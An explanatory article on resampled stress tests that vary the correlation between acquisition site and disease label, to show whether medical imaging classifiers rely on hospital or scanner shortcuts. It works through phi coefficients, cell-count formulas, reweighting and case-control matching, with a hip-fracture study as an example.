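# Resampled stress tests that vary the correlation between acquisition site and disease label

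## Why the hospital can stand in for the disease, and how the test exposes it

A resampled stress test checks whether a medical imaging model recognises a disease or just the hospital an image comes from. The evaluator draws several test sets from one pool of images from two hospitals. The disease is much more common at the first hospital in one set, equally common at both in another, and more common at the second in a third. The same finished model is tested on every set, so only the mix of images changes. If the model relies on signs of disease, its performance should hardly change. If it relies on the hospital, its performance falls as the link between hospital and disease weakens, and the steepness of the fall measures how strong that reliance is.

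An image can reveal which hospital it came from. Hospitals own scanners of different makes and run them with different settings. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that place their own small token in the field of a chest X-ray. Hospitals also treat different people. A referral centre for lung disease has a higher proportion of diseased images than a screening clinic does. When developers pool images from the two, anything that identifies the hospital also predicts the disease, a danger familiar in radiology since Zech and colleagues' 2018 study of pneumonia models. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. The source of an image, whether hospital, scanner or individual device, is usually called its site.

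### Training a classifier and scoring it

A classifier starts as a network with arbitrary weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Developers feed it thousands of images, each labeled diseased or healthy based on a radiologist's report or a laboratory result. The network gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and the training procedure compares that score with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The network can therefore learn to use any feature that lowers the error, whether it is a shadow on the lung or the typeface of a hospital's marker.

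Developers hold back some of the images, usually a random share, and score the finished model on them. Plain accuracy is the share of all images the model gets right. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images it calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy images it calls healthy. Both depend on the cut-off developers choose, which is the score above which the model calls an image diseased. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that calls every image healthy gets 50% however rare the disease is. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly drawn diseased image scores higher than a randomly drawn healthy one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the model tends to rank healthy images above diseased ones,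 which is rare in ordinary testing but not in a stress test.

### A toy case with two hospitals

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 images, 500 from each of two hospitals. Disease is present in 80% of the images from site 1 and 20% of those from site 2. Grouping the images by disease and site gives four cells.

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | a = 400 | b = 100 | 500 |
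| Site 2 | c = 100 | d = 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The correlation between site and disease in such a table is the phi coefficient:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here φ is (160,000 − 10,000) / 250,000, or 0.6. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two variables that each take two values. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) use it to measure the link between device and disease, and credit Pearson with introducing it and Cramér with defining it for tables of counts. It equals 0 when disease is equally common at both sites, +1 when all the diseased images come from site 1 and all the healthy ones from site 2, and −1 when the reverse is true. By convention, site 1 is the one where disease was more common in training, so a positive φ always means the link runs in the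 same direction as in training.

When the row totals and column totals are all equal, as here, φ is the difference between the two disease rates, 0.8 − 0.2. With unequal totals, the range of φ shrinks. If half the images come from each site but only 10% of all images show disease, φ cannot rise above one third, even if every diseased patient is at site 1.

A model that has learned only to tell the two hospitals apart calls every image from site 1 diseased and every image from site 2 healthy. On a held-out set with the same make-up as the training set, it gets 80% right, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% each and an AUROC of 0.80. These scores look respectable, even though the model has learned nothing about the disease. On a balanced test set (φ = 0), it gets 50% right. On an inverted test set, where 20% of site 1 images and 80% of site 2 images are diseased (φ = −0.6), it gets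 20% right.

A second model uses only signs of disease and is correct on 75% of images, regardless of site. A third uses both site and signs of disease, and is correct on 95% of images where the two agree (diseased at site 1, healthy at site 2) and 60% of images where they conflict.

| Accuracy of a model that uses | φ = 0.6, as in training | φ = 0, balanced | φ = −0.6, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
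| site only | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| disease only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| both | 88% | 77.5% | 67% |

A developer who chose by the left-hand column would pick the model that relies only on the hospital over the one that relies only on the disease. Breaking the results down by hospital would not reveal the problem, because the site-only model is right on 80% of the images at both site 1 and site 2. The problem appears only when the developer also splits each hospital's images by disease. At site 1, the model's sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is zero.

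The arithmetic works because the model does not change, so its accuracy within each cell stays the same. The evaluator alters only how many images each cell contributes. The fall in performance can mislead on its own, because the model in the table that uses both kinds of evidence depends on site and still beats the disease-only model on the balanced set.

### Why a random held-out set cannot show it

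A random held-out set comes from the same data as the training set, so it carries the same link between site and disease. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that testing on such a set gives a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same distribution. That guarantee does not extend to a hospital mix that differs from the one in training.

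They distinguish two ways a model with a good held-out score can go wrong. In the first, the shortcut improves the score. Their example is a skin-lesion network that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, which may rest partly on information that is not in the picture, so a model that ignored the ink would score worse on held-out images. But that model would work better in a clinic where it is used before the doctor has drawn anything.

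In other cases the image contains enough evidence of disease for a model to do without a shortcut, but a model that uses something else can fit the training data just as well. Many models then perform equally well on the held-out set, and which of them training produces is more or less an accident. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values of the last training stage. The ten performed almost alike on the standard test set of 3,712 images. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from training, their AUROC values varied more than sampling noise would readily explain (one-sided p = 0.007). A parallel trial with ten skin-condition models gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but only for type IV did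 the variation look like more than noise (p = 0.03), and the team treated that result as exploratory.

The retina result implies that two models trained the same way, with the same held-out score, may depend on site to different degrees. An evaluator checking for shortcuts therefore has to test the particular model that a hospital plans to use.

### Readable, useful, used

Much of the research on site effects tests whether a network can tell hospitals apart. It usually can, but this shows only that site is *readable*, meaning that it can be identified from the image. Site is *useful* if knowing it helps predict the label in a given data set. It is *used* if a particular model's predictions depend on it, which is what a resampled stress test measures.

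Readability is the easiest to establish. The standard tool is a probe. Researchers freeze a network, pass images through it, and train a simple classifier to predict the site from the network's internal output. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, did this with brain MRI scans of 546 people from six sites, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score for site was 0.948 with a network pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans and 0.956 with an untrained copy whose weights were still random. Rahbar then shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 volume elements and, without using a network, still got 0.95 in a subset of 331 people. No clinical or demographic attribute scored above 0.41 in any of the networks. Adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis barely lowered the score for site, though unrecorded differences between the patients, such as how much they moved in the scanner,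 may still contribute. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a high probe score is not by itself evidence that a network has learned a shortcut.

Microscope slides also contain information about the hospital they came from. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for reuse in many tasks. A simple classifier using one model's output identified the medical centre with an accuracy of 0.993, compared with 0.83 for the type of cancer.

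Usefulness is a property of the data set and can be computed without looking at any images. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) call it utility and measure it as mutual information, which is how much knowing the site reduces uncertainty about the label. In the toy case, that uncertainty is 1 bit without the hospital's name and 0.72 bits with it, so the utility is 0.28 bits before their corrections for chance. The inverted test set has the same utility, because mutual information measures the strength of an association but not its direction. A stress test has to distinguish the two sets, which is one reason to describe them by φ, whose sign gives the direction.

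Pavlak and colleagues call readability "detectability", and they showed that a correlation with the diagnosis can inflate it. They labelled images as containing an artefact that did not exist, assigning the label at random but more often to malignant images, and trained networks to predict it. The networks did much better than chance because they recognised the malignant lesions. The apparent detectability disappeared once the researchers controlled for the diagnosis. Likewise, when site and disease are correlated, a network trained to predict site can do better than chance by recognising the disease.

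An image attribute can be detectable without being useful for predicting the label. In a public set of 25,331 skin-lesion images, Drenkow and colleagues found skin colour fairly detectable (0.424) but of no utility for telling malignant from benign (0.000). The year of collection, which may stand in for the clinic or the camera, was highly detectable (0.862) and the most useful attribute on their list, though its utility was only 0.052. An attribute that is both highly detectable and useful is a risk. To measure that risk, Pavlak and colleagues added visible compression damage to some training images, more often to malignant ones, and tested the resulting models on a set where every benign image had the damage and no malignant image did. As the correlation between damage and malignancy in the training data grew stronger, performance on this set dropped quickly to below chance. This result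 is the worst case for an easily visible mark, and it doesn't show how much a given model relies on the traces a real clinic leaves in its images.

The clearest evidence that a model may encode an attribute without using it concerns age. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained models to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. In one training set, the patients with fluid were on average 11 years older than those without; in another, the team had removed the age gap. They also strengthened or weakened the age signal inside the models during training. This let them compare models that encoded age about equally well, with a typical error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so a probe for age would not have distinguished them. Among these models, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of the patient's age for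 those trained on the balanced data, and by 47% for those trained on the biased data.

Brown and colleagues also describe an acne model in which age was predictable and strongly linked to the diagnosis. The model's performance varied with age, but changing how strongly it encoded age had no clear effect on that variation (p = 0.07). This doesn't prove that the model ignored age, but it shows that a model can't be assumed to use a shortcut just because an attribute is predictable and linked to the diagnosis, and performance varies with it.

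Terminology is not settled. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit of more than 20 detection methods and defines a shortcut as any dependence between a network's internal output and a sensitive attribute that remains after accounting for the label. This definition requires only that the attribute be readable from the internal output, so both groups of chest X-ray models would probably count as having a shortcut. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It distinguishes "cue encoding" from "cue reliance" and requires an intervention to show reliance, either by manipulating the cue, comparing the same tissue under different scanners, or disrupting the association between cue and label, as resampling the test set does.

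### The name, and when the test is wanted

In engineering, a "stress test" runs a system beyond its normal operating capacity to find its weak points. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) applied the term to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) credits them with introducing it there. One of their tests added the words "and true is true" to the end of the second sentence, which doesn't change the correct answer. The accuracy of the best of six models fell from 74% to 47%, where guessing gives 33%.

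D'Amour and colleagues gave "stress test" the broader meaning that medical work has adopted; *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a prostate cancer study, still refers to their list of common stress tests. They describe three kinds. A stratified evaluation compares performance across groups within one test set. A contrastive evaluation alters single inputs and looks for changes in the output. A shifted evaluation tests the model on data whose distribution differs from the training distribution in a specific way. The resampled stress test is a shifted evaluation, but it only changes the proportions of existing images, whereas most others require corrupting images or collecting new ones.

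That makes the test attractive in the common case where a team has trained a model on pooled data, or has tried to correct one that relied on site, and wants to know how much the model still relies on site. The best answer would include external validation, a test on a hospital that supplied no training data, but often no such hospital is available. Of the 705 studies of adapted foundation models that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed, with searches up to August 2026, only 173 (24.5%) had confirmed independent external validation.

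The resampled test requires only a site label on every test image and some images in each of the four cells. A failure of the second requirement is easier to miss. If site 2 contributed no diseased patients, cell c is empty, and resampling cannot bring φ down to zero as long as the set keeps diseased images from site 1 and healthy ones from site 2.

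## Building test sets with a chosen correlation

If all four cells contain images, an evaluator can build test sets with different correlations between site and disease by choosing how many images to take from each cell. The order of the steps matters because each decision limits the ones after it.

The first step is to choose an attribute to test, which can be the hospital, the scanner model or a patient characteristic, as long as it has two values. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested whether chest X-ray models depended on the patient's sex.

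Next, the evaluator splits the data into training and test sets by patient, so that nobody has images in both. Otherwise, the model may do well on a patient only because it saw that patient in training. Many patients have several images. For example, the 2,183 chest X-rays in the test set that Müller and Berens used come from 827 people. Repeat images also make a test set look larger than it is, since five X-rays of one patient carry less information than one X-ray from each of five patients. Taking one image per patient avoids this, and the worked example below assumes one image per patient.

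A random split can leave the rarest cell almost empty, so reserving test patients cell by cell is safer. Bender and colleagues had data on 295 people, each scanned with one of two photoacoustic devices, which combine laser pulses with ultrasound. They set aside 16 people from each cell for testing, 64 in all, and trained on the rest.

The evaluator then counts the test images in each cell and sets the share of images that show disease and the share that come from site 1, keeping both the same in every test set. Otherwise, if images from site 2 were blurrier and their share rose as φ fell, performance would fall even for a model that ignored site.

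The remaining choice is φ, and the useful values include the training data's φ, zero, and at least one value of the opposite sign. The chest X-ray experiment shows why it matters to include the training value. Müller and Berens trained on data with a φ of about 0.9 and tested on the original test set, a balanced one and an inverted one, none of which matched the training data. Their uncorrected model for detecting fluid around the lungs had an AUROC of 0.79 on both the original and balanced sets and 0.46 on the inverted set. Anyone who saw only the first two results would conclude that the model ignored the patient's sex.

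The same team also trained models to find drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and used an artificial filter effect as the attribute. The original test set contained no filtered images, so the formula for φ divides by zero and φ is undefined. The AUROC of 0.99 on that set therefore cannot be plotted against φ with the balanced (0.92) and inverted (0.74) results.

Correlations of +1 and −1 are possible but awkward because they leave two site-label cells empty. The test then measures sensitivity only at one site and specificity only at the other.

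### From φ to the four counts

The simplest choice is to set both shares at one half. Each row and each column of the table then adds up to N/2, where N is the number of images in the test set. Since a + b and a + c both equal N/2, b must equal c, and by the same reasoning a equals d. The formula for φ becomes (a² − b²) / (N/2)². Because a + b is N/2, this simplifies to (a − b) / (N/2), which gives:

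a = d = N(1 + φ)/4

b = c = N(1 − φ)/4

The first line covers the two cells that are overrepresented in the training data, diseased images from site 1 and healthy images from site 2, and the second line covers the other two. Bender and colleagues prove the same result in terms of proportions, and the training sets they built follow it. With 96 people and φ = 0.75, two cells hold 42 people each and the other two hold 6 each.

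To see what the formula demands of real data, take a pool of 2,000 held-out images:

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Site 2 | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Total | 450 | 1,550 | 2,000 |

The φ of this pool is 0.42. The evaluator cannot take more images from a cell than the cell contains, so N(1 + φ)/4 cannot exceed 400, and N(1 − φ)/4 cannot exceed 50. The largest possible N is therefore 1,600/(1 + φ) or 200/(1 − φ), whichever is smaller. The table gives the results, with cell counts rounded to whole images.

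| φ | Diseased, site 1 | Healthy, site 1 | Diseased, site 2 | Healthy, site 2 | Largest N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 400 | 44 | 44 | 400 | about 888 |
| +0.4 | 117 | 50 | 50 | 117 | about 333 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| −0.4 | 21 | 50 | 50 | 21 | about 142 |
| −0.8 | 6 | 50 | 50 | 6 | about 111 |

The balanced set uses a tenth of the pool. N peaks at 900, when φ is 0.78 and the test set includes every diseased image from both sites. At lower values of φ, only the 50 diseased images from site 2 limit N. Adding healthy images would therefore not enlarge the balanced set, but ten more diseased images from site 2 would raise it from 200 to 240.

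An evaluator can use the largest N available at each φ or the same N throughout. Using the same N makes the points easier to compare by eye, but here it would limit every test set to about 111 images, even at φ = +0.8, where 888 are available. Sample size affects the noise in estimates of sensitivity, specificity and AUROC but not their expected values, so there is little reason to discard images just to keep the sizes equal.

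### When the shares are unequal

A test set that is half diseased looks nothing like most clinics. An evaluator who wants a more realistic share can use a general version of the formula. If p is the share of diseased images, q is the share from site 1, and s = √[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)], the counts are:

| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | N[pq + φs] | N[(1 − p)q − φs] |
| Site 2 | N[p(1 − q) − φs] | N[(1 − p)(1 − q) + φs] |

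Keeping the pool's own 22.5% disease share allows a balanced set of 444 images instead of 200. The extra images are all healthy, and the set still contains 50 diseased patients from each site, so the larger set gives a more precise estimate of specificity but not of sensitivity.

The general formula also shows how far unequal shares narrow the range of φ, since no cell can hold fewer than zero images. If the two sites supply equal numbers of images and the disease share p is below half, φ must lie within ±√[p/(1 − p)]. The limit is 0.54 at a disease share of 22.5% and about 0.18 at 3%, a plausible figure for a screening programme. At 3%, a φ of 0.15 means disease is more than twelve times as common at site 1 as at site 2 (5.6% against 0.4%), although the correlation may look weak.

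The range of φ can also be asymmetric. If 20% of images show disease and 20% come from site 1, φ can reach +1, because the images that show disease can be the same ones that come from site 1, but it cannot fall below −0.25. With these shares, an evaluator could reproduce a strong positive training correlation but could not build a test set with an equally strong negative one.

### Where the design comes from

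The method began in research on text. In *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), Landeiro and Culotta studied what happens to classifiers when the training data link the label to a third variable, such as the writer's gender, and that link later changes. In one experiment, the classifier had to tell from people's tweets whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles. From data on 6,000 users, with equal numbers of men and women in each city, the researchers drew training and test sets in which the proportion of men who lived in New York ranged from 10% to 90%. They kept the overall shares of each city and gender constant, changed no labels, and averaged the results over five draws.

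An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 85% to 60% as the difference between the training and test links grew. Landeiro and Culotta also tried a correction that gives the classifier the person's gender as an extra input during training and averages over both genders at prediction time. The strongest version was about 20 points more accurate than the ordinary classifier under the largest shifts, and at most about 2 points less accurate than its rivals when the link stayed the same.

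They described each data set by the proportion b, here the share of men who live in New York. With equal shares, φ = 2b − 1, so their settings run from φ = −0.8 to φ = +0.8. Their graphs plot accuracy against the difference between the test and training correlations, which can be as large as 1.6 in either direction. On this axis, a drop of 0.8 might mean that the correlation disappeared (from 0.8 to 0) or reversed (from 0.4 to −0.4). The axis suited their experiment, in which they retrained the classifier for each setting. A resampled stress test has one finished model with one training φ, so plotting performance against the test set's φ is clearer.

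Landeiro and Culotta's second data set shows the effect of unequal shares. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the third variable was whether the film was a horror film. About 18% were. If half of the reviews are positive, even b = 0.9 gives a φ of only about 0.37, so the differences on their graph stop at 0.7. Accuracy changed much less than for the tweets, which they attribute to the scarcity of horror films.

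In a third data set, the correlation reversed naturally. The classifier had to identify Canadian politicians' parties from their speeches. The Liberals governed in the earlier of two parliaments and the Conservatives governed in the later one, so the correlation between being a Liberal and being in government went from +1 to −1. Resampling the earlier parliament could not have produced a test for this change, because it had no Liberals in opposition and no Conservatives in government.

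In a longer paper, *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, Landeiro and Culotta (2018) named the problem "confounding shift" and acknowledged that strongly biased samples are smaller. They illustrated the sampling with 100 people divided equally among four cells. By the formula above, a set in which 90% of the men live in New York can include only about 55 of the 100 people. The smaller sample mattered little to the researchers because they had thousands of people to draw on, but it matters much more in a medical data set with 50 patients in its rarest cell.

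Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a general sampling framework for clinical notes from more than one institution in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*. Their task was to detect mentions of drug abuse in 4,405 notes. Such mentions appeared in 41.1% of the notes from the University of Washington and 19.8% of those from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records. The gap probably reflects how people selected the notes at each source more than how common drug abuse was among the patients, but a classifier can still exploit it.

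The framework describes the link by a ratio, α, the rate of positive notes at one source divided by the rate at the other. The user sets the two rates in the training data, the share of notes from each source, and the α wanted in the test set. The test-set rates are then calculated from these values. Suppose the training rates are 50% and 20%, as in Ding and colleagues' experiments, and each source supplies half of the notes. The overall rate is then 35%. If the test set must keep that overall rate but have the second source's rate at 2.5 times the first's, the rates must be 20% at the first source and 50% at the second, the reverse of the training rates.

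Ding and colleagues drew 2,000 training notes and 500 test notes for each setting, never used a note twice, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They considered 17 values for the share of notes from each source and 201 values of α, but had enough notes for only 1,287 of the 3,417 combinations.

They also found that their grid was unbalanced because they had spaced the values of α evenly from 0 to 10. Only 20 of the 201 values lay below 1, where the link runs in the same direction as in training, and 180 lay above it. Even steps in φ, or in the logarithm of α, cover both directions equally. Testing both directions matters because the correction they borrowed from Landeiro and Culotta helped when the link weakened or reversed, but made performance slightly worse when the link became stronger than in training.

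### Converting between measures of correlation

Studies report the link between site and disease in several ways, and the table shows how these correspond when both shares are one half. Here α is the disease rate at site 1 divided by the rate at site 2.

| φ | Cramér's V | Disease rate at site 1 / site 2 | α | log α (base 10) | Images in the two cells favoured in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
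| +0.9 | 0.9 | 95% / 5% | 19 | +1.28 | 95% |
| +0.6 | 0.6 | 80% / 20% | 4 | +0.60 | 80% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% / 50% | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.6 | 0.6 | 20% / 80% | 0.25 | −0.60 | 20% |
| −0.9 | 0.9 | 5% / 95% | 0.05 | −1.28 | 5% |

Cramér's V measures association in tables of any size. For a two-by-two table it equals the absolute value of φ, so a study that reports V needs to state the direction of the association separately, as does one that reports mutual information.

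The "inverted" test sets of Müller and Berens correspond to the bottom row. In those sets, 95% of the images have combinations of disease and attribute that were rare in training, which gives φ = −0.9 when the shares are equal.

With equal shares, α = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), or equivalently φ = (α − 1)/(α + 1). Like φ, log α is symmetrical around zero, but it has no upper limit. Readers need to check which base a study uses for the logarithm and how it numbers the sites. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses base 10, and its training data have a negative log α (−0.6) because the first-named site has less disease.

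None of these conversions holds when the shares are unequal. An α of 4 means a φ of 0.6 if half of the images show disease, but only about 0.11 if 3% do. α also depends on whether it compares the proportions of diseased or healthy patients. With a 3% disease share and equal sites, disease might be four times as common at site 1 (4.8% against 1.2%), yet the proportions of healthy patients at the two sites are almost the same (95.2% and 98.8%). Swapping the disease and healthy labels only reverses the sign of φ. A study that gives all four cell counts avoids these problems, because readers can calculate any measure from them.

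### Which performance measures survive a change of prevalence

Fixing the share of diseased images at one half changes the prevalence, often drastically, and some performance measures change with it. Sensitivity is computed only from diseased images and specificity only from healthy ones, so adding more of either kind does not change their expected values, provided the new images come from the two sites in the same proportions as the old. The same is true of balanced accuracy and of AUROC, which is computed from pairs of one diseased and one healthy image.

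Predictive value does change with prevalence. The positive predictive value is the share of patients the model calls diseased who really are. For a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, it is 80% when half of the patients have the disease and 11% when 3% do. A predictive value taken directly from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to the predictive value in a clinic. An evaluator who needs the clinic's value should calculate it from the model's sensitivity and specificity and the clinic's prevalence.

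The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between predictive value and sensitivity, has the same weakness. Random guessing scores about 0.5 if half of the images are positive and about 0.03 if 3% are. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure. It holds the overall share of positives constant between training and test, and reports separate results for shares of 20%, 48% and 72% in the clinical notes.

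Even AUROC is comparable between test sets only if the proportions from each site stay the same within the diseased group and within the healthy group, and keeping φ the same does not guarantee this. For example, the toy-case model that recognises only the hospital can have different AUROCs on two test sets with φ = 0.3 and equal numbers of images from each site. If half of the images show disease, 65% of the diseased images come from site 1, and the AUROC is 0.65. If 10% show disease, 95% of the diseased images come from site 1, and the AUROC is 0.75. This is another reason to keep the shares fixed along a performance curve, and to state them when comparing curves from different studies.

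For sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy, the evaluator should choose one cut-off on separate validation data before building the test sets, then apply it to every test set. Choosing a new cut-off for each φ would mean testing a different classifier each time.

### Subsampling and reweighting

The most direct way to obtain the four counts is subsampling, drawing the required number of images at random from each cell without replacement. In the example, the balanced set includes all 50 diseased images from site 2 but only 50 of the 400 from site 1. A different draw would select a different 50 and give a slightly different result. Repeated subsampling reduces this variation by averaging the results of many draws.

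Reweighting keeps every image but changes how much each one counts. An image's weight is its cell's target share divided by that cell's share of the pool. In a balanced set, each cell's target share is 25%. Diseased images from site 2 make up 2.5% of the pool, so each gets a weight of 10, while those from site 1 make up 20% and each get a weight of 1.25.

With both shares at one half, this comes down to a weighted average of the results at the two sites. Bender and colleagues give the formulas:

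sensitivity at φ = (1 + φ)/2 × sensitivity at site 1 + (1 − φ)/2 × sensitivity at site 2

specificity at φ = (1 − φ)/2 × specificity at site 1 + (1 + φ)/2 × specificity at site 2

They also derived a version for AUROC and used these formulas to calculate performance at every φ from −1 to +1 with the same 64 test patients.

Averaging sensitivity, specificity or AUROC over a very large number of subsamples gives the same result as reweighting, which takes one step and uses all the data. The advantage of reweighting over a single subsample depends on φ. The table shows the uncertainty in sensitivity for the example pool, in percentage points, assuming a true sensitivity of 80% at both sites.

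| | φ = 0 | φ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, one subsample | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Standard error, reweighting or the average of many subsamples | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Standard deviation between subsamples | 2.6 | 1.7 |

At φ = −0.8, reweighting hardly helps, because 90% of the estimate rests on the same 50 patients whichever method the evaluator uses.

In the bottom row, the spread of results across 100 subsamples understates the margin of error. Every subsample includes the same 50 diseased patients from site 2, so the spread does not reflect the chance that those 50 are unusual. As φ becomes more negative, the spread shrinks while the real uncertainty grows. At φ = −0.8, the spread is a third of the true standard error.

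A bootstrap within cells gives a better estimate. The evaluator resamples the patients in each cell of the pool, with replacement, to the cell's original size, recalculates the whole result, and repeats this many times. Bender and colleagues did so 1,000 times, drawing 16 patients per cell, or 64 in total. For the model they trained without any link between device and disease, the AUROC at φ = 0 was 0.77. Its 95% interval was wide, from 0.64 to 0.88, because there were so few patients.

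Reweighting can hide a shortage of images, because it works however few a cell contains. Subsampling makes the shortage visible, because N shrinks to 111, whereas a reweighted curve stays smooth even if a cell holds only three patients. In the example, each diseased image from site 2 counts 18 times at φ = −0.8, so a single wrong label among them moves the sensitivity by 1.8 percentage points. A reweighted result should therefore always come with the four cell counts.

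Reweighting with a bootstrap is better for most purposes. Subsampling is still useful when the evaluator needs an actual set of images, for instance to send to a company that will run its model but not release individual scores.

### What has to stay the same

Subsampling, repeated subsampling and reweighting all assume that the distribution of images within each cell, P(image | disease, site), stays the same while the proportions of the cells, P(disease, site), change. The 50 diseased patients from site 2 therefore have to represent all the diseased patients that the hospital would see if the disease were many times more common there. But a real hospital might see more disease because it had begun to accept sicker patients, whose images would look different.

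Ding and colleagues define the shift purely by the rate of positive labels at each source and point out that the definition leaves out the text of the notes, so it does not assume that the text stays constant. In a resampled test, random drawing within each cell keeps the text or images constant. An evaluator who picked the sharpest 50 of the 600 healthy images from site 1 would change the images along with the proportions.

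Random drawing also preserves any differences between the cells. If the diseased patients at site 1 are older than those at site 2, they will be older in every test set, and changing φ will also change the link between age and disease.

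## Matching on many variables at once

Hospital and age are rarely the only attributes correlated with disease. For example, a patient who has fallen goes to the emergency department, the doctor marks the X-ray order as a priority, and staff use a nearby scanner. Scanner, department, priority, age and symptoms then all predict a fracture, and any of them may be detectable from the image.

A four-cell table cannot separate these attributes, and larger tables soon have too many cells to fill with the available images. Each extra two-valued attribute doubles the number of cells, so crossing 19 attributes with disease gives 2²⁰ cells, more than a million.

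Balancing the attributes one at a time is not enough either. Suppose 80% of patients scanned on scanner A in the emergency department or scanner B in the outpatient clinic have a fracture, compared with 20% in the other two combinations. If all four combinations are equally common, half of the patients on each scanner and half of those in each department have a fracture, so φ is 0 for both attributes. But a model that recognises the combination can still be right 80% of the time without using any information from the bone.

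Case–control matching does not need the table. The evaluator keeps every diseased image (a case) and pairs it with a healthy image (a control) from a patient with similar attributes. If the matches are close enough, the attributes no longer predict disease in the resulting test set, even in combination.

### The hip-fracture study

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) is an early example. The team collected 23,602 hip radiographs from 9,024 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. About 3% showed a fracture, according to software that read the radiologists' notes. The team also recorded five patient attributes (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 hospital process attributes, such as scanner model, department and order priority. Of these 19 attributes, 15 were significantly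 associated with fracture.

To build their classifier, they shrank each image to 299 × 299 pixels and passed it through a network pretrained on everyday photographs. They then condensed the network's 2,048 output numbers into ten that captured most of the variation between images, and fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of those ten numbers into a probability of fracture. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers. The same method identified the scanner with an AUROC of 1.00 and the order priority with an AUROC of 0.79.

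The training set had 17,587 images, of which 572 showed a fracture. The test set had 5,970 images from other patients, 207 of them with a fracture. To find controls, the team used Gower's method, which combines categories and numbers in one distance. For a category such as the scanner, the difference between two patients is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For a number such as age, the difference is the gap between the two values divided by the range in the data. The distance is the average of these differences. For example, if ages in the data span 90 years, two patients of the same sex in the same department, aged 80 and 71 and imaged on different scanners, have differences of 0, 0, 0.1 and 1, and a distance of 0.275. For each fracture image, the team chose the closest healthy image not already used.

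The table combines the published AUROCs with the sensitivities and specificities in Badgeley, Zech and colleagues' 2018 preprint of the same title.

| How the team chose the healthy images | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scanners in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them (ordinary test set) | 0.78 | 74% | 74% | 11 |
| At random, one per fracture | 0.77 | 75% | 77% | 10 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 66% | 9 |
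| Matched on all patient attributes | 0.67 | 75% | 55% | 8 |
| Matched on patient and hospital process attributes | 0.52 | 74% | 37% | 6 |

The random sample had about as many images as the matched sets and the same share of fractures, so its result confirms that neither sample size nor fracture prevalence caused the later fall in performance. With full matching, the 95% interval was 0.46 to 0.58, which includes chance performance.

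The loss is all in specificity because every set contains the same 207 fracture images. The team chose a new cut-off for each set, but it barely changed. False alarms rose from 49 of 209 healthy images in the random sample to 128 of 204 in the fully matched set.

An evaluator who had matched only on age and sex, often the only attributes available, would have found almost nothing wrong. The order of the rows doesn't show how much each attribute contributes, because adding symptoms to the matching also happened to equalise the odds of fracture on the two main scanners. The drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may therefore be partly due to the scanner.

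### Checking the matches

A control can have a small Gower distance and still differ on the attribute that matters most. With 19 attributes, a different scanner adds only 1/19, or about 0.05, to the distance, so the nearest control may well come from another scanner. An evaluator mainly worried about the scanner can require an exact match on it and use the distance for the other attributes.

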